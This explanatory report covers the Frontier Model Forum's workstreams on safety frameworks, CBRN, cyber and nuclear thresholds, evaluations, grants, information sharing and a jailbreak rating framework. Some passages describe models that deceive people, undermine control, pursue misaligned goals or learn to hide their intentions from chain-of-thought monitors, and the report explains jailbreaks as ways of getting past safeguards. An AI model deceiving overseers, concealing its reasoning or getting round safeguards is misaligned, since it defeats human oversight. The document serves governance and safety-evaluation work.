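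In its fourth report, the Frontier Model Forum described three jobs that outside assessors could do. They can check a company's own tests, apply different tests of their own choosing, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum did not say that any of these should be compulsory. It wrote that members "often differ" in their aims and methods for outside assessment, and that it was describing practices because no agreed standards existed. The Forum had seemed to promise more in the Components brief, but this statement is more informative than claiming a consensus without giving its terms.

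### Autonomous behaviour after 2024

The Forum's position on autonomous AI changed between April and June 2025. In April it included "some categories of advanced autonomous behavior" among the things developers test for, and noted that some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control. By 18 June it saw an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover autonomous behaviour alongside CBRN and cyber threats. On 30 June it treated autonomy as one of three primary areas for safeguards.

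Not every member's framework covered all three areas, so the Forum wrote that each covered "two or more" of them. This wording allows for a company that leaves out autonomy, as Meta did. According to METR, the other five all covered autonomy in some form by December 2025. Much of the shift probably came from Amazon and Microsoft, which included autonomy when they published their frameworks.

The main concern the five companies share is that models could automate AI research and speed up progress faster than anyone can manage the risks. Anthropic had refined its own threshold for this in March 2025, separating a model that can fully automate entry-level research from one that could dramatically accelerate AI development.

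The Forum's category is wider, as it also includes systems that pursue goals in conflict with what people intend. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind is the only member that lists such misalignment as a separate area of risk. The Forum described training methods meant to give models appropriate goals, but considered it an open question whether they work reliably.

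## How the workstream fits with the Forum's other work

The safety frameworks workstream was one of five that the Frontier Model Forum described in August 2024. The other four covered biological threats, cyber attacks that use AI, the security of AI models and systems, and safety evaluations. Safety evaluations are the tests that developers use to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

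The Forum divided the work between questions specific to one field, such as how to measure a model's understanding of synthetic biology, and questions that apply to any threat, such as what a framework should contain.

### How the list of workstreams changed

The evaluations workstream ran for the shortest time and produced two briefs in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July, after interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. The Forum advised developers to test both the model alone and the full system with its safeguards. It also suggested that they publish some test questions and keep the rest private, so that later models could not learn the answers in training.

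The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published that December, sorts evaluations by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful help users can still get from the model once those safeguards are in place. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine.

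A developer with a safety framework needs all of these. Capability evaluations and uplift studies help show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and safeguard evaluations help show whether the protections are good enough. This overlap may explain why the Forum merged the two general workstreams. It still mentioned a workstream on evaluations in the December brief, but by June 2025 its website menu no longer listed one. In its December 2025 annual report, the Forum listed both evaluation briefs under frameworks. It had promised another brief on how deeply and how often to test, but its publications list doesn't include one on that subject.

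The Forum changed the workstream's name between June and December 2025, from "Safety Frameworks" in the June menu to "Frontier AI Frameworks" in the annual report. The Forum has given no reason. In February 2026 it was still using the old phrase in the name of its report series, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

The Forum then added a workstream on nuclear and radiological threats, bringing the total back to five. It left the new workstream out of the annual report, although an archived copy of its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page dates from 2 December 2025. The workstream was on the Forum's website menu by March 2026, and the Forum had the same five in June.

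### From general guidance to a single threat

The frameworks workstream sets out the general structure of a framework, and the threat workstreams apply it to their own subjects. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, for example, lists common approaches to thresholds "in the biological domain" among the workstream's aims. The cyber workstream has the equivalent aim.

In its biosafety thresholds brief of 12 May 2025, for example, the Frontier Model Forum began with the four kinds of threshold from its general brief of February 2025 and found that capability thresholds were the most common in biology. It then compared its members' frameworks and found that most contained some version of the same threshold, which it called "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared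 with the other resources available to them.

These were the closest equivalents in the six frameworks in May 2025. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics:

| Firm | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
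| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Carry out scientific protocols that greatly increase their ability to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft | Someone with medium skills, such as a STEM education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |

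The thresholds are similar, but they differ in some ways despite the shared label. A person with a technical education could count as medium-skilled in Microsoft's framework and as a novice in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on resources instead of training.

Advice alone cannot provide a laboratory or dangerous materials, so the Forum recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more assessment or stronger safeguards. Its technical report on thresholds took the same approach a month later, so the biology workstream may have influenced the frameworks workstream as well as being influenced by it.

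To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, the Forum suggested testing for the skills that would-be attackers lack, a method from its first technical report. It named five tasks for biology: working out ideas for a threat through expert-level reasoning, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon, releasing it, and carrying out biological research autonomously. Different tests suit different tasks. For example, biosafety experts can probe a model for dangerous ideas, while an uplift study can show whether the model helps novices fix a failed laboratory procedure. The Forum advised developers to combine several kinds of evidence but could not say which combination would be enough.

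The Forum followed much the same outline in its February 2026 report on cyber risks. There it admits, in almost the same words as in the biosafety brief, that its members had not agreed on what counts as "significant" help.

Nuclear security fits the pattern less well. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a January 2026 research update from the Forum, reported that experts were most worried about the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. A thief's main obstacle is getting the material, which makes it hard to identify any nuclear knowledge that is dangerous by itself. Companies also can't easily set meaningful thresholds, because much of the information about threats and weak points is secret. The Forum set no nuclear threshold and suggested that testing and strengthening the facilities' own security might be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

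### How each workstream consults experts

The Forum has described the biology group's methods in the most detail. Besides the "bi-monthly" meetings, it has disclosed that participants in the threshold discussions came from universities, industry and government. For the nuclear work, the Forum named its outside partner, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The center says the two organisations facilitated consultations over the second half of 2025, with virtual meetings in July and October.

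The Forum's cyber work seems to rely more on its own members. In 2024 the Forum set up a standing group of specialists from member firms. It based the February 2026 report on discussions among member firms and mentions no outside participants.

When describing its work on frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum refers to member firms and external experts only in general terms. The best-documented event is a public side event that the Forum held at the Paris summit in February 2025, on how to develop frameworks and bring them closer to global standards. The Forum later named all ten panellists.

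### What each workstream has published

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates. The Forum's list does not sort them by workstream, so the count below uses the workstream given in the annual report or on the workstream pages, and goes by subject where neither gives one. It counts cyber and AI security together, as the annual report does.

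| Workstream | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, including evaluations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| AI-Bio | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| AI-Cyber and AI Security | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| AI-Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No clear workstream | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The frameworks entry for 2023 is the Forum's definition of red teaming. The Forum published it before it had workstreams and later put it on the frameworks page.

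The frameworks workstream's last publication on frameworks in general was the report on third-party assessments of 4 August 2025. The only later publication that could count as its work is the cyber report, which the Forum described as extending the series on frameworks "to the cyber domain specifically". That report belongs to both workstreams, and the table puts it under cyber. An archived copy of the Forum's publication list from October 2025 has no brief or report on any subject newer than the one on third-party assessments, and the next one came out in late January 2026.

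The six issue briefs of 2026 are spread across the Forum's work:

- The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January) has no stated workstream. It concerns the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, which developers can monitor for signs of deception. The Forum recommended that developers generally avoid training this reasoning to "look nice", since a model might then learn to hide its intentions.
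- The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February) belongs to AI security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May) belongs to the members' information-sharing agreement. The Forum lists it on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page.
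- The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June) fits AI security by subject. One proposal in it is that no agent in a high-risk use should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once.
- A brief on testing models in several languages (July) covers both CBRN and cyber risks, so it has no obvious single home.
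- The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) (July) fits AI-Bio. The Forum warned that agents and specialised biological tools may together have dangerous abilities that developers would miss by testing each alone.

### The jailbreak rating framework

In November 2026, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announced version 1.0 of a method for scoring jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The method is used to judge how serious a particular failure is. Despite its name, it is not a safety framework in the sense of the Seoul commitments, and the Forum connected it with the cyber and security workstreams.

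An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The scores combine into a tier, which should help companies fix the worst jailbreaks first. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a report for Tom's Hardware, Ferreira (2026) compared the method to CVSS, which security teams commonly use to score software flaws. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity scale, which it had worked on with partners in its Glasswing security programme. The Forum's announcement does not mention that draft, so any influence on the method is speculation.

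The Forum invited outside experts and organisations to comment until 21 December 2026 and promised an updated version after consulting its members. It also planned to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. This process is better than the one behind the issue briefs because outsiders can object to a specific text before the next version, and a test of agreement between assessors could show that the method doesn't work. But the members still decide which comments to accept. Executives from five of the six members praised the framework in the announcement, which included no statement from Meta.

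### Grants for outside research

The AI Safety Fund, which the founders promised in October 2023, pays for research and does not write guidance. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations) provided its money. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second round in November 2025.

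Some of the grants produced tests that a company could use to apply its safety framework. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed a test of 322 questions, some with microscope images, to see whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

The Fund was further removed from the companies at first, when the Meridian Institute managed it. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum, which AI developers control, then took over managing the grants for independent research on those developers' models.

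### Private information-sharing

All six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The agreement is voluntary and separate from the workstreams. It covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, in nine permitted ways. One is to inform their internal policies and governance frameworks, so a company could revise its safety framework because of something it learned in confidence.

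In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It planned to extend the arrangement to other frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in April that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. That is hard to reconcile with Meserole's statement to Congress two months later that the members had not discussed how to counter distillation. Perhaps the companies had not yet begun sharing, or were sharing reports of attempts without discussing a response.

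The Forum has also used shared information to write guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts, which may come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It has used the information to build datasets for testing models on these prompts as well. Neither the guidance nor the datasets appear on the publications list. The Forum considers some material too sensitive to release and intends to share it privately.

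The list is therefore a poor measure of how active any workstream is. The frameworks group may have done little since August 2025, or it may have kept meeting without publishing. Some of its work may also have shifted to standards. Meserole wrote in June 2026 that the Forum was contributing to standards efforts, and drafts or advice for a standards body would not necessarily appear on the Forum's list.
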